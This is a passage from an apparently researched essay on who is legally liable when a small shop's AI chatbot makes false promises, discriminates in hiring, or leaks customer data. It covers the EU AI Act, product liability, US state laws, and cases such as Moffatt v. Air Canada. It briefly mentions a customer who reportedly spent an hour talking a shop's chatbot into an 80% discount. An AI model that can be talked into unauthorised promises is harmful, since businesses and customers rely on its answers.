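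A shop is very unlikely to become a model provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that retrains a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. The computing power needed for training grows roughly in line with the amount of text. If the original model had learned from 10 trillion words, the shop would have to retrain it on more than 3 trillion to become its provider, while five years of customer emails might contain 5 million.

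### How a shop can become a high-risk provider by accident

Suppose the shop uses its customer-service AI to rank 60 job applications. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A business also takes over those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

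Those duties include managing risks, checking data quality, writing technical documentation and making sure the system is accurate and secure. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank on a list of questions for companies that build recruitment tools on someone else's model. They conclude that the company that builds the tool is ultimately responsible for compliance, although it may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model provider. A twelve-person shop would be much less likely than a bank to get that information.

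The 2026 amendments specify that the original provider must help by supplying adequate documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and allowing technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful vendor of customer-service chatbots will put that in its terms. An owner who uses the chatbot to rank job applications anyway would then have all the provider's duties and no right to the vendor's help.

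Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines that would make this exclusion harder to abuse. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider ruled out high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A vendor whose instructions explained how to sort job applicants could not avoid the high-risk classification by putting a disclaimer in the small print.

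It is much safer for the shop to buy a tool made for recruitment and remain a deployer. Article 26 would then require the shop to:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign a competent person to oversee the system;
- make sure that any data it controls are relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and report problems;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
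- tell applicants that the system helps to make decisions about them.

A shop could manage most of this with good instructions. A rejected applicant's right to an explanation of the AI's role would be harder for the shop to meet, because the vendor would have most of the evidence.

### What already applies, and what relief do small firms get?

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the original Act.

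| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as exploiting people's age or disability | Providers and deployers | February 2025, with some additions in December 2026 |
| Support staff in learning about AI | Providers and deployers | February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
| Document general-purpose models | Model providers | August 2025; August 2027 for older models |
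| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Providers | August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content | Providers | August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Label deepfakes | Deployers | August 2026 |
| Follow the high-risk rules, including Articles 25 and 26 | Providers and deployers | December 2027; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

High-risk systems already on the market when those rules start will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. A shop could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2027 and use it for years without the Act's protections for applicants.

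The AI Office and national authorities were due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But in July, Data Protection Report noted that most member states were not on track to appoint their authorities in time.

Small firms face lower maximum fines. A large company that breaks the transparency or high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, which generally have fewer than 250 employees, the limit is the lower of the two. A shop with sales of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000. The amendments extended this limit and a simpler form of technical documentation to somewhat larger "small mid-caps", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

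The training duty is also lighter now. A firm must still take steps to improve its staff's understanding of AI, but it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A half-hour session on the chatbot would probably be a reasonable start for the shop. But Article 26 has no exemption for small deployers. A shop that uses a high-risk system will have the same basic duties as a supermarket chain, and only its maximum fine will be lower.

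### Who pays for defective software?

EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service after that date, so the old rules will generally still apply to a chatbot that a shop has used since 2025.

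A manufacturer is a company that develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts its name on it and presents itself as the maker. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer. If a defective model makes a product unsafe, an injured person can claim from both the model provider and the company that built the product. A shop that presents a chatbot as its own could also be liable. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity.

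The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work. The shop therefore couldn't recover any of the $60,000 in the earlier example. Its customers couldn't claim for leaked addresses either, because reading an address doesn't destroy or corrupt it.

Liability is less clear when a chatbot's wrong answer leads to an injury. If the chatbot overstates a shelf's weight limit and the shelf falls on a customer, the customer could argue that the chatbot software was defective. The software's manufacturer could reply that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. Courts will have to decide whether an AI system's answer is part of the software or only information.

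Injured people get help with evidence, and the shop would find the same help useful. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can't avoid this liability by contract, so the liability caps in AI companies' terms don't protect those companies from an injured customer's claim. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in other AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

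### Colorado and other US states

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law that gave developers and deployers separate duties. Its 2024 law covered AI that plays a substantial part in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Developers had to give deployers information about the system's risks and limits. Deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact.

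Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the risk programme and the impact assessment only if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended and made the developer's assessment available to consumers. The exemption was sensible because it relieved a small firm only where the developer had already done comparable work.

None of these duties took effect. The legislature first postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law still separates developers from deployers, but it relies mainly on documentation, notices to consumers, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. The furniture shop's returns chatbot would fall outside both versions, but they might cover a tool that decided which customers could pay in instalments.

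Several other states have simpler rules that reach small businesses.

| State | Rule | Does it reach a twelve-person shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | A business must disclose that it is using AI if a customer clearly asks, and can't blame the AI for breaking consumer law | Yes |
| Maine | A business may not mislead customers into thinking a chatbot is human | Yes |
| California | A defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Yes |
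| Illinois | Employers must give notice when they use AI in hiring, and the AI must not discriminate | Yes; employers with a single employee can be covered |

A shop can comply with the Utah and Maine rules by giving the same short notice that the EU requires. California's rule applies to companies that developed or modified the AI as well as those that used it. A shop can still argue that it isn't liable because it took reasonable care or because another company was at fault.

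### Air Canada and Google answer for their AI

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot said that passengers could apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

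Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument remarkable. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

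The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal had no reason to consider whether a software supplier should share the cost. But its reasoning applies easily to a furniture shop, whose customers shouldn't have to check a chatbot's answer about returns against the rest of the website.

In June 2026, a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries it shows above search results. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court rejected the defences that users could check the information themselves and that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier leaves open whether the ruling will stand.

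The ruling suggests that a notice saying "AI can make mistakes" may not protect a shop from liability. It offers less guidance on how to divide liability between providers and deployers, because Google both makes the model and publishes the summaries. A shop that uses someone else's model could be liable on the same reasoning, even though it can't improve the model as Google can.

### Can a vendor be liable as well?

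*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether job applicants can sue the company that supplied employers with software for processing applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has a disability, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's software rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its software discriminates. Workday denies this.

In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the main claims continue. US discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and the judge found that Workday could be an agent if employers had handed it their traditional job of screening applicants. In May 2025, she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claims on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. As of early 2026, the court had not decided whether the software discriminated.

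So a vendor can't necessarily avoid a discrimination case by pointing out that its customer made the hiring decision. The Workday case is only limited help to the furniture shop, because it depends on laws that mention an employer's agents, and no similar law covers invented discounts. Even if Workday loses, employers will still be responsible for their own hiring.

### Does an AI agent act for the business that deploys it?

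Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in their essay that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company is bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name, and it is liable for the mistakes of people it hires to write summaries. Excusing a company because it used AI would give it a reason to replace careful employees with less reliable software.

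Customer protection is a strong argument for holding a shop to its chatbot's promises. A shopper can see which shop made the promise, but usually can't find out which vendor built the chatbot or which model wrote the sentence. The shop also chose to use AI and benefits from it, so it shouldn't be able to disown only the promises that lose it money.

But liability improves the technology only if the liable party can change it. Schneier hopes liability will force Google to make its summaries more accurate, and cites the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing because a summary falsely called him a sex offender. Google can retrain its model or stop showing summaries about people. The furniture shop can correct its returns policy or switch the chatbot off, but it can't make the model harder to trick.

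Reed and colleagues think this gap between responsibility and control weakens the comparison with human staff. An AI system can fail in ways that a manager wouldn't expect from a person, and its explanation of a decision may have nothing to do with the real cause. They also note that the law doesn't always hold people responsible for their agents or machines, and that responsibility often depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. They would keep the business that uses the AI mainly responsible, but give its suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm.

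The deployer may also lack the evidence to defend itself. Piernot observes that the company that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the records it needs.

The shop could compensate the customer and then recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault. This is fair in principle, because the customer doesn't have to investigate the supply chain. It can work for a bank that has negotiated its contract and can afford experts, but it mostly fails for a small shop.

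Suppose the chatbot tells 40 customers that delivery is free. The shop honours the promises at $60 each and loses $2,400. With the same $1,200 cap as in the earlier example, it can recover at most half of its loss, even if the vendor was entirely to blame. It would also need the vendor's records to prove that the shop's own help text wasn't the cause.

Schneier and Sanders are right about who should answer to the customer, but their rule doesn't settle who should ultimately bear the loss. To recover losses caused by the vendor's own failures, the shop would need a right to the vendor's records and a contract that didn't cap such claims so low.

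### The shop's false promise

The shop will probably be held responsible if its chatbot makes an ordinary false promise, such as a plausible but wrong delivery date or a slightly generous returns period. In Europe, consumer and contract law will usually decide the case, and the AI Act leaves consumer law in place. Telling customers that they are talking to AI satisfies the Act but doesn't invalidate what the chatbot told them.

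An absurd promise is different because the customer has reason to doubt it, as the one who reportedly spent an hour talking a British shop's chatbot into an 80% discount must have done. A UN model law on automated contracts, which Reed and colleagues cite, makes a business responsible for its system's transactions unless the other side knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in a way the business didn't intend. A model law binds no one until a country adopts it, but many courts reach similar results through their rules on mistakes. The model law's rule is a good one for chatbots because it protects customers who trust a believable answer without rewarding those who manipulate the system.

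### The shop's data leak

In the EU, people whose addresses leak can claim compensation under the GDPR. As the controller, the shop can avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, and that a controller must prove its security was appropriate. An owner who never asked how the vendor protects order records would find that hard to prove.

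The vendor is directly liable if it breaks its own duties under the GDPR, for example by failing to secure the data. It is also liable to the shop for the companies it hires to process the data, which may include the model provider. If both the shop and the vendor are responsible, a customer can claim full compensation from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

Suppose a leak exposes 300 customers and a court awards each of them €100, the amount that Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 for simple loss of control over personal data. The shop pays €30,000, but if the vendor was 80% responsible, the vendor's share is €24,000. The vendor may argue that its contract limits its liability to a year's fees, and the GDPR doesn't clearly settle whether such a cap applies between the two companies.

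A shop in the United States would face state privacy laws and negligence claims. The Snowflake litigation suggests that courts may let such claims proceed against both a supplier and its business customers, at least at first.

If the shop built the chatbot itself, it has no vendor to share the cost. To share the cost with the model provider or the cloud host, it would have to show that one of them broke a duty of its own, but the most likely cause of the leak would be the code that the owner's coding agent wrote to connect the chatbot to the order records.
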